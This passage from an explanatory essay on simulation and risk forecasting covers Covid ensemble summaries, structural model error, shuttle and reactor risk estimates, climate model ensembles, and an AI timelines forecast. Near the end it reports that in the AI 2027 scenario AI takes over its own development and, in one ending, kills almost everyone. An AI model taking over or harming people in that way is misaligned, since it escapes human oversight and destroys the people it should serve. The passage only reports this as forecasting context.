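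Suppose the hospitals can admit 300 patients a day. Demand exceeds that capacity in every run, for about 23 days, but the 75th percentile never reaches 300. A reader of the chart could wrongly conclude that the hospitals have at least a 75% chance of coping throughout the epidemic. The daily percentile correctly gives the chance of exceeding capacity on a particular date, which is useful for planning that day's staffing, but someone deciding whether to build a field hospital needs the chance of exceeding it on at least one day.

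Daily percentiles are reliable when the curves never cross, so that the run ranked 50th on the first day is still 50th on the last. In real ensembles, the curves usually cross. Juul and colleagues helped to forecast Denmark's epidemic in 2020, using a model whose inputs they sampled from ranges based on published research and expert opinion. One ensemble of 500 curves projected daily hospital admissions from May to October on the worst-case assumption that Danes would stop social distancing. If the curves had never crossed, a quarter of the peaks would have been above the 75th percentile for their day, but 67% were. The share was 54% in a second ensemble, which used a moderate assumption about distancing, and 38% in a third, which used the best-case assumption. These figures measure how badly the daily percentiles represent the ensemble, and the ensemble can also be wrong about the real epidemic.

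### Ranking curves and counting events

Juul and colleagues propose ranking whole curves from most to least central and then shading the area that the most central ones cover. They call the result a curve box plot. One way to produce the ranking is as follows:

1. Draw 50 curves at random from the ensemble and mark the area between the lowest and highest of them on each day.
2. Give a point to every curve in the ensemble that stays inside this area for the entire period.
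3. Repeat with new random draws, 100 times in all, and rank the curves by their points.
4. Shade the area covered by the top half of the ranking.

A curve that leaves the area for even one day gets no point for that draw, so this method penalizes unusual shapes. A less strict version gives partial credit for each day inside the area. In one of the Danish plots, the credit halved with each week into the future because forecasts are less reliable further ahead. Analysts can also give more points to curves that fit the data so far, or rank the curves by a chosen feature, such as peak height.

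The shaded area contains at least half of the curves in full, including their peaks, but its upper edge may not resemble any of them. If the analyst ranks the runs in the hospital example by the date of their peak, the peaks of the middle half span 50 days. The top of the shaded area then stays at 400 for 50 days, although no run stays above 300 for more than 23 days. A planner who read the upper edge as a possible epidemic would order far too many supplies. A plot of the central half also leaves out the other half of the runs, which may include the worst.

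For many decisions, it is simpler to extract the relevant number from each run before summarizing. An analyst interested in peaks records the highest value in each run, which gives 500 peak sizes. The analyst can then report their median, percentiles and exceedance curve, as with a set of losses, and either summarize the dates of the peaks separately or plot them against the sizes.

The length of a crisis also matters, because a hospital may be able to handle very high admissions for a few days but not for six weeks. Juul and colleagues therefore calculate the share of runs that have at least *y* admissions a day for at least *x* consecutive days. If half of the runs have at least 300 admissions a day for 20 consecutive days, the estimated probability of this is 50%. They repeat the calculation for many values of *x* and *y* and show the results as a coloured map. When *x* is one day, the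 map gives the exceedance curve of the peak. If some runs are more credible than others, the analyst weights them accordingly instead of counting all runs equally.

In the Danish worst-case ensemble, the chance of 200 or more admissions on at least one day was below 50%, and the chance of 400 or more a day for 40 days was below 1%. With 500 equally weighted runs, "below 1%" means fewer than five runs, so the second figure is much less certain than the first.

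### Collecting whole runs from several teams

Analysts can count such events only if the runs have been kept. During the pandemic, projects that gathered forecasts from many teams usually asked each one for a set of weekly percentiles. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which supported the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, switched to collecting whole runs in mid-2022. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, using the hub's second round of projections.

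The Hub set four scenarios, combining two possible booster campaigns with two assumptions about how well vaccines would work. Teams submitted up to 100 runs for each scenario and outcome. The comparison covered cases in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands, with three models for each. That made 5,920 runs, which the researchers also converted into the usual weekly percentiles.

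The runs contained information that the weekly percentiles left out. In 10% of them, total cases or deaths exceeded the preceding year's total. This share can't be calculated from the percentiles, because a run that is high in October may be low in January, and the percentiles don't show which values came from the same run. The runs also showed how many waves to expect, how large they might be and when they might come. The 10% figure combines countries, outcomes and scenarios, so it isn't the probability of such an increase in any one country.

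Sherratt and colleagues also found a large difference in the upper tail. For cases in Spain, the top of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 a week per 100,000 people when they pooled all the runs, but only 173 when they took the median of the three models' percentiles. Most of this sixfold gap comes from how they combined the models, not from collecting individual runs. The median of three percentiles is the middle one, so it stays the same however high the highest is. When the researchers pooled the models' weekly distributions instead, they got almost the same result as from the runs. The higher figure is also imprecise, because only about three of the 300 pooled runs for each scenario lie above the top of the interval in any week. The middle of the distribution hardly changed with the method.

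Keeping whole runs also lets analysts reweight them as data arrive. Sherratt and colleagues gave more weight to runs that had been close to the numbers reported so far, whichever model or scenario they came from. This narrowed the range, and in Spain it reduced the influence of runs with high case numbers all winter. The weights improved the median accuracy score by only about 1%, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 11% better to 5% worse. Weights based on all 31 weeks of data improved the typical score by 23%, but no later observations were left to test them on.

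Percentiles are still useful because they fit in small files and some statistical methods produce them directly, without simulating any runs. Sherratt and colleagues conclude that little is lost by using them to compare central estimates over the short term.

### Uncertain inputs in CovidSim

In March 2020 a model from Imperial College London, later released as CovidSim, contributed to the UK government's shift towards suppressing Covid-19. It simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Imperial's report gave a single figure for deaths under each combination of measures and assumptions about the virus. Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later examined how much those figures depended on uncertain inputs.

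The model has 940 inputs. With advice from its developers, the researchers tried varying 60 of them and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated all values within it as equally likely. Testing every combination of just three values for 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs, so the researchers used an adaptive method, which starts with one value for each input and adds more values only where they change the result most. The method then fits a formula to the results, from which the distribution of deaths can be calculated. It took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

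Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The time to becoming infectious mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic. The other two inputs describe how people and governments respond, so laboratory research on the virus would do little to reduce uncertainty about them.

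In the scenario with stricter controls, Imperial's report gave 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The mean across the uncertain inputs was almost twice as high, and the far tail reached five or six times the reported figure. In both scenarios, the report's single run fell near the lower end of the central 68% interval, so roughly five in six outcomes were worse. The stricter controls greatly reduced the number of deaths but made it harder to predict in relative terms, since the relative spread of deaths was three times the average relative spread of the inputs, compared with twice under the looser controls.

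Each run gives a single number for total deaths, so this distribution avoids the problem of peaks on different days. Actual UK deaths were still well above the range in the stricter scenario, and the looser one fitted better but not well. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Varying 19 inputs showed that a single run was falsely precise, but it didn't correct the scenario or the model. Imperial had not claimed to predict the death count months ahead, though. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and the wider distribution doesn't undermine that.

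### The dispute over point forecasts of deaths

In June 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two statisticians published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020), which lists predictions that turned out far too high. New York had prepared to need up to 40,000 intensive care beds, but about 4,900 were in use when the number began to fall. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

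Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, thought both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that a single number would describe pandemic deaths poorly even if it came true. Part of their case is based on how epidemics grow. If infections grow at a rate *r*, they multiply by exp(*rt*) after *t* days. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 a day. After 40 days, infections will have multiplied by about 55, 403 or 2,981. The average is 1,146, almost three times the result for the middle rate.

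With a wider distribution of growth rates, the average may not exist at all. Let R be the total growth over some period, so that infections multiply by X = exp(R), and let R be exponentially distributed with rate λ. Then

P(X > x) = P(R > ln x) = exp(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ),

which is a Pareto tail with exponent λ. Taleb and colleagues simulate a million draws with λ = ½, for which the mean is infinite, and a single draw dominates the rest. In a real epidemic the size of the population sets a limit, but the example shows how ordinary uncertainty about growth produces an extreme tail.

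Ioannidis and colleagues accept much of this. They call the attack on point forecasts a "strawman" because, they say, serious modellers would never summarize a skewed distribution with one number, and they recommend reporting the full predictive distribution. Both sides favour cheap precautions such as masks, but they disagree about what history shows about the tail and how long to act on that risk.

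The historical evidence comes from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which analysed 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found a tail exponent below 1. Ioannidis and colleagues object that these are the most famous outbreaks and that thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without being recorded. Taleb and colleagues reply that extreme value theory is meant for studying the largest events, and that the exponent stays below 1 in random subsets of the data.

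A Pareto tail keeps the same exponent above any higher threshold, so choosing only large events is not in itself a flaw. But if an outbreak that killed 2,000 people is more likely to be missing than one that killed two million, the tail will look heavier than it is. Random subsets of the 72 can't reveal this, because they all come from the same incomplete list. A government deciding how to respond to the first reports of a new virus also needs the probability that the outbreak will become a large epidemic, which even a perfect list of large epidemics would not give.

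The other disagreement is about how to respond as knowledge of a disease improves. Taleb and colleagues maintain that learning more doesn't change the tail's properties, and that waiting for data leads to more deaths. Ioannidis denies having advised governments to wait. He and his colleagues accept that immediate lockdowns made sense when tens of millions of deaths were possible, but say that governments should have reassessed them as evidence arrived. Ioannidis and colleagues have a strong argument when the threat is a particular virus. If 1% of infected people die, deaths can't exceed 1% of the population in a single wave, unless hospitals fill up or the virus changes. Taleb and colleagues stress both exceptions. Their argument is strongest for the first weeks of an outbreak, and for preparing for diseases that nobody has seen yet.

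Ioannidis and colleagues also point out that "the worst case" has no definite value, so a planner has to choose a percentile. They ask whether society should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost. They want the extreme harms of countermeasures to get the same attention, and cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths by 2025. Taleb and colleagues answer that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable. Their argument is a reason to distrust a calculated average, but it doesn't settle which of two dangerous options a government should choose.

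Some of the failures on the list looked different later. Ioannidis and colleagues listed a warning by Ashish Jha of Harvard that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September 2020 as a failure because daily deaths fell soon after he gave it, but the count did pass 200,000 that month. When they wrote, the world had recorded about 450,000 deaths. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* reports a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021.

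Forecasts of deaths are also hard to score because people react to them. Taleb and colleagues note that a warning may prevent the outcome it describes. Ioannidis and colleagues worry that modellers will use this to excuse any error. One way to distinguish a prevented outcome from a modelling error is to rerun the model with the restrictions and behaviour that actually occurred and see whether it matches the observed deaths.

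Reporting a full distribution only partly solves the problem, because the distribution may be too narrow. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million one- to four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. While cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the 95% intervals. Central estimates did poorly too. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models were no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted by Taleb and colleagues, wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

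### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners avoided forecasting by preparing for a "reasonable worst case", a scenario meant to be challenging yet plausible. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the country had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. The national risk assessments contained only one other scenario for infectious disease in people, a much smaller outbreak modelled on the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003.

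| | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2014 assessment | 750,000 | 200 |
| Deaths, 2016 assessment | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| Deaths, 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 200 |
| Response assumed in 2019 | None | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, so it fell in the wide gap between the two scenarios. Like SARS, it was caused by a coronavirus, and the assessments had no scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. Given the recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS, Hallett rejects the defence that nobody could have foreseen one.

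The last row of the table shows that the two columns measure different things. The influenza figure is the toll if nobody tries to stop the disease, whereas the other is the toll after a successful response. Comparing them makes influenza look thousands of times worse, partly because planners assumed they could contain the other disease but not influenza. Hallett finds that the influenza scenario led officials to treat mass illness as inevitable and to plan for coping with it. They gave too little thought to testing, tracing and isolation, which might have reduced it.

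A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% covers pandemics of every severity, and the briefing gave no probability for one as bad as the worst case, so a hurried reader could wrongly combine the two figures into a 3% annual chance of 750,000 deaths. An exceedance curve would have given a separate probability for each death toll.

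UK ministers had planned for a severe epidemic but did not act quickly when one threatened. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month", although it found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, then the head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government had concentrated on how likely the worst case was and gave too little attention to what was likely to happen. A central projection that already showed hospitals running out of beds would have been harder to dismiss as improbable than an extreme scenario.

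Hallett recommends replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios that take account of prevention, and giving less weight to likelihood when deciding what to prepare for. This fits Sedwill's evidence if the two apply at different times. Years before an emergency, a low probability is a poor reason to leave a devastating disease out of the plans. Once an outbreak has begun, ministers need to know which outcomes are likely and which are merely possible, and need new estimates as the data change.

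Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat before the pandemic, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. Writing and maintaining detailed plans for each scenario takes staff and money, but a simulation that produces one severe epidemic can produce thousands of others with little extra effort. Planners could choose a handful that differ in speed, severity and route of transmission.

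The government's 2022 risk assessment added more general pandemic scenarios. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that the government, in its reply to the inquiry, agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), updated that July, listed the recommendation on simplifying emergency planning structures as closed, but not the one on risk assessment.

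## Why many runs of one model hide structural uncertainty

The thousands of epidemics that a planner can simulate with one model all follow the same equations. If the model leaves out a way that the virus spreads, adding runs makes the results look more precise without correcting the omission.

### Sampling error shrinks, structural error does not

The lognormal loss from the earlier sections has a median of $10 million and a mean of $30.8 million. Suppose the model omits the failure of a key supplier, which happens in one year out of ten and adds $92 million to the loss. The true mean is then $40 million, so the model's mean is $9.2 million too low.

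The modelled loss has a standard deviation of about $90 million, which gives the average of N runs a standard error of 90/√N. The structural error is 9.2 for any N. Together they produce a typical error of

√(90²/N + 9.2²).

| Runs | Typical 95% interval for the mean ($ million) | Typical error against the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 to 48 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 25 to 36 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 29.0 to 32.6 | 9.2 |
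| 1,000,000 | 30.6 to 31.0 | 9.2 |

The interval from 100 runs is wide enough to include the true mean of 40, but the interval from 1,000 runs is not, and a million runs only narrow it further around the wrong value. The software calculates the interval from the runs, which contain no information about the supplier.

Economists make a similar distinction when using survey data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision from identification problems, which remain however large the sample grows. He considers identification problems the main difficulty in much empirical research.

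### The chance that the model is wrong

Structural error matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(event) = P(event | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(event | model flawed) × P(model flawed),

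where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a million runs produce no disaster. By the 3/N rule, the risk of disaster if the model is sound is below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. If there is also a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, this adds 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The total is then up to about 103 in a million, 34 times the bound from the runs. A billion runs would lower the total only to about 100 in a million, whereas checks that halved the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it. The bound from the runs equals the risk from a flaw at about 30,000 runs, and beyond that the analyst's time is better spent testing the model.

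Both of the 1% figures are guesses, though evidence can inform the first. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Serious errors are probably more common, since many never lead to a retraction.

They also suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately for flaws. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but they left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error was a fault in the calculation. Faulty input records, like those in the retracted study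 of income losses, can do similar damage.

The chance of disaster if the model is flawed is harder to estimate. One starting point is the probability an informed person would have given before seeing the model. A flaw removes the reason for thinking the risk extremely small, though it doesn't make disaster likely.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, put the risk from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. Their corrected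 estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion, so finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist speaking about a later collider mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40, though no one can be that sure of an argument.

If a model gives a probability of one in a billion, a flaw in the model probably means that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. If the model gives a moderate probability such as 10%, the true risk could just as well be lower, and a small chance of error hardly changes the answer anyway.

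Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

A second argument can reduce the extra risk if it doesn't depend on the first. With three independent arguments for safety, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. If there is a 0.1% chance of a shared mistake that would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a thousand.

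### Space shuttle risk estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 flights, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

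The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

The managers' number didn't come from a large simulation. In a document Feynman quoted, NASA contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment" and argued that success had to be very likely because the shuttle carried people. NASA did use a mathematical model to calculate how far hot gas would erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets, the part that failed on Challenger. Feynman wrote of this model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Its builders had fitted a curve to data points, some of which were twice as high as the curve and some half as high.

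A careful simulation would have estimated the risk better than the managers did, but would still have missed a large part of it. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk of earlier flights using NASA's risk model, which by then reflected 30 years of flights. The risk of losing the shuttle was about 1 in 12 on the first flight and hardly fell over the first 25. At 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss.

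In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Without that knowledge, the model's risk estimate for the time just before Challenger's last flight was about a fifth of the hindsight figure. A detailed study at that time would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, however many runs it used. The hindsight figure also comes from a model, but Benjamin and colleagues found comparable or larger gaps in the failure records of some early uncrewed rockets.

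### The Reactor Safety Study's error bands

In 1975 US regulators published the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed estimate of the risk of nuclear power accidents. It traced how combinations of failed parts and human errors could melt a reactor's core, and used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty in the failure rates through to the result. The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (equivalent to 100 reactors running for 200 years) and put the uncertainty in its results at a factor of five.

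Three years later, an independent review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the error bands were too narrow. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) blamed thin data, questionable statistics and poor treatment of failures with a common cause. The original study had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100 without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

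The worst example concerned the control rods that shut a reactor down. The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the rods fail independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion. In an alternative model, whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that all of them do, which gives one in a million. The study took the square root of the product of these two figures, which is one in a billion. Their ordinary average is one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues found no reason to prefer the square root, and thought it better to publish bounds than a single number in such cases.

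The review also discussed how some readers mistook the study's medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution are a factor of five below and above the median, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the true factor is 20, the mean is more than five times the median. An error band that is too narrow therefore makes the mean too low, even when the median is right.

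The nuclear industry's own critics agreed that the error bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the mean was most likely 12 times too high and the error bands 13 times too small. In January, ten weeks before part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the Lewis findings and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

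Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, because most of the world's reactors differ from the two in the study and because Fukushima counts as one accident despite three meltdowns there. The observed rate is also just inside the factor of five. But Benjamin and colleagues trace Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to causes outside the study's scope, including poor control-room instruments and operators' mistakes. They attribute only Fukushima to a known type of risk, which gives one accident per 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. This slim evidence suggests that the study estimated the dangers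 it included fairly well and that most of the error came from those it left out.

Fukushima also shows why common causes of failure matter. The plant had several backup generators, but Gray and colleagues note that the generators stood close together, so one flood could disable them all.

### Varying the inputs and collecting more models

The simplest remedy is to vary the model's inputs, as researchers did with CovidSim, but this can't correct errors in the equations. Critics of the AI 2027 forecasting model therefore focused on the shape of its growth curve.

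Running several models built by different teams can reveal differences between equations. The best-known example is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which collects climate simulations from research groups around the world. Its members are not a random sample of possible models, because groups volunteer, some submit several versions, and many borrow code. For example, Britain's UKESM1 and Australia's ACCESS-CM2 use versions of the same atmosphere model, and both have a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. An analyst who treats them as independent evidence for high sensitivity partly counts the same code twice.

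Models can also share errors without sharing code, because their builders rely on the same theories and face the same limits. Computers are too slow to simulate individual clouds over the whole planet for a century, so the models in the project approximate clouds with formulas. Robert Wills and colleagues (2022) compared sea temperatures observed between 1979 and 2020 with simulations from 16 climate models, each run many times from slightly different starting conditions. The eastern equatorial Pacific and the Southern Ocean had cooled slightly, a pattern that hardly ever appeared in the runs. The cooling could be a rare natural fluctuation, or all 16 models could share an error.

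Shared errors limit what an ensemble can achieve. If each of n models has a typical error σ, and a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to all of them, the average of the models has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 30 models each have a typical error of 1°C and share half of the variance of that error, their average has a typical error of 0.72°C. The differences between the models reflect only the half they don't share, so an analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error of 0.13°C. Even an unlimited number of such models would leave an error of 0.71°C, because adding models reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. Similarly, adding runs of one model reduces only sampling error.

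A few members can also pull the average away from other evidence. Mark Zelinka and colleagues found in 2020 that climate sensitivity in 27 of the project's newest models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. It exceeded 4.5°C in ten of them, mainly because of how they represented clouds. A simple count would put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 37%, yet the IPCC's likely range ends at 4°C. For its 2021 projections of global temperature, the IPCC combined the simulations with observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity instead of averaging the models equally. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2022 that researchers who still used the plain average, which includes the most sensitive or "hot" models, could overstate future warming.

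### Weighting the models

Bayesian model averaging weights the models instead of counting them equally. The analyst gives each model a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that model, and rescales the results to add up to one. The final forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by these results.

We could apply this to the shuttle by giving 99% of the prior weight to the managers' risk of 1 in 100,000 and 1% to the engineers' 1 in 100. The average risk starts at about 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times the managers' figure even though the engineers' figure has so little weight. Twenty-four safe flights barely change the weights, because most flights succeed under both models, and the average falls to about 1 in 11,000. After the loss of Challenger, the engineers' model has 89% of the weight and the average risk rises to about 1 in 110.

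The example shows two weaknesses. For rare disasters, the data may not separate the models until a disaster has happened, so the first forecasts depend almost entirely on the prior weights. The method also assumes that one of the listed models is right. In hindsight, the risk of the early flights was closer to 1 in 10 than to either model's estimate. As data accumulate, the weight usually settles on the best model in the list, even if it is a poor one, and the forecast again looks more certain than it should. The Reactor Safety Study's treatment of control rods started from the same averaging formula. Lewis and colleagues accepted the formula provided the list of models was complete, but the study had only two models, one of which they thought absurd.

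### Adding an explicit error term

Analysts can also admit that the model is wrong and estimate by how much. They write

real outcome = model output + discrepancy,

and give the discrepancy its own probability distribution. In each run, the computer draws a discrepancy and adds it to the output. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, split the discrepancy into two kinds. Analysts can measure internal discrepancy by experimenting on the model, for example by letting a constant vary over time or adding random noise. External discrepancy comes from limits that no such experiment can reveal, and has to be estimated from expert judgement and past errors. When one model feeds another, they recommend drawing a discrepancy at each stage, so that errors in the first model carry through to the second.

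Dent and colleagues consider even a rough allowance, such as an extra 10% error, much better than none, but it may still be far too small. In the example of the missing supplier, 10% of the mean is about $3 million, a third of the actual gap. A 10% allowance is practically useless for a risk of one in a million, because an omitted cause of disaster can raise such a risk a hundredfold.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the calculated risk by a factor taken from the history of similar projects. A system that has operated at least 125 times, with signs that its risk has levelled off, needs no extra margin. For a complex new system built under time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, so a result of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 100. Under the worst conditions, the addition can reach nine times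 the calculated risk. These factors rest mostly on a few space programmes, and a project's own managers may be reluctant to admit which category it belongs in. A single multiplier also does not identify the dangers that the calculation missed.

### Bounds without weights

If nobody can defend a set of weights, the analyst can report the full range of answers that fit what is known. Economists call this partial identification. Gray and colleagues do something similar with probability boxes, pairs of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the evidence.

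Their sum of five quantities, introduced in the first section, shows how each assumption narrows the result.

| What the analyst assumes | Chance that the total reaches 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Each quantity lies between 0 and 1 | 0 to 100% |
| In addition, all values of each quantity are equally likely | 0 to 20% |
| In addition, the quantities are independent | 0.026% |

To derive the 20% limit, let p be the share of cases in which the total reaches 4.5. Within those cases, each quantity averages at most 1 − p/2, the average of the highest fraction p of its values. The total therefore averages at most 5 × (1 − p/2). This average must be at least 4.5 because the total is at least 4.5 in all those cases, so p is at most 20%. Some forms of dependence reach this limit exactly.

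Manski values bounds because they let readers see how much of a conclusion comes from the assumptions and decide which assumptions to accept. He reports that many researchers still insist on exact predictions, even when those predictions rest on weak foundations, and calls the result "incredible certitude".

Bounds such as 0 to 20% on a risk may be too vague to settle whether to go ahead with a project. Without weights there is no single expected loss, so the decision maker needs another rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule depends entirely on the ends of the range, and Dent and colleagues warn that such results can be extremely sensitive to the exact limits chosen. If each of the five quantities could reach 1.1 instead of 1, the upper bound in the second row would rise from 20% to 36%.

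### When an explicit model still beats judgement

These problems don't make unaided judgement more reliable. Dent and colleagues point out that a gut feeling is also a model, with assumptions that nobody has written down. Other people can check an explicit model, which is how Lewis and colleagues found the mistake with the control rods.

A very simple model can be enough to give a useful estimate of risk. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's range safety officer had counted failures among earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that slightly under 1 in 100 was achievable with special care. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubles the risk. This calculation included almost nothing about the shuttle itself, yet it came far closer than the managers' estimate to the eventual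 record of 2 losses in 135 flights.

The engineers' judgement was also good, so the comparison isn't simply between models and people. Lewis and colleagues observe that betting odds on horse races match the results remarkably well because experienced bettors see many races, but they are more wary of judgements about events nobody has experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. An explicit model is most likely to beat judgement when records of comparable cases exist but the people judging have had little feedback or have a stake in the answer. Without such records, the model's inputs are judgements too. Writing them down still helps others criticize them, but the output deserves no more confidence than the inputs.

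Models are also better at ranking dangers than at measuring their total. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators were paying these too little attention. Six months after their review appeared, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island caused a slow leak that the operators misread. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff they could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, with due regard for the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision. Such comparisons work best when the designs have similar weaknesses, because a danger missing from the model then affects them all about equally. If the missing danger affects only one design, the ranking can be as wrong as the total.

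## Simulated dates for advanced AI

There are no past arrivals of superhuman AI to use as data, so a model that forecasts one depends even more on its builders' judgement than a model of reactors or shuttles does. A well-documented example is the simulation behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills almost everyone in 2030. The simulation has since received a detailed technical critique, and its builders have revised it several times.

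### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumes no major catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

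The simpler of their two models extends a trend found by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes 80% of the time. The best public model in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic each guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need, then simulated how long AI would take to reach it. They added time for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted a little because companies have better models than they have released.

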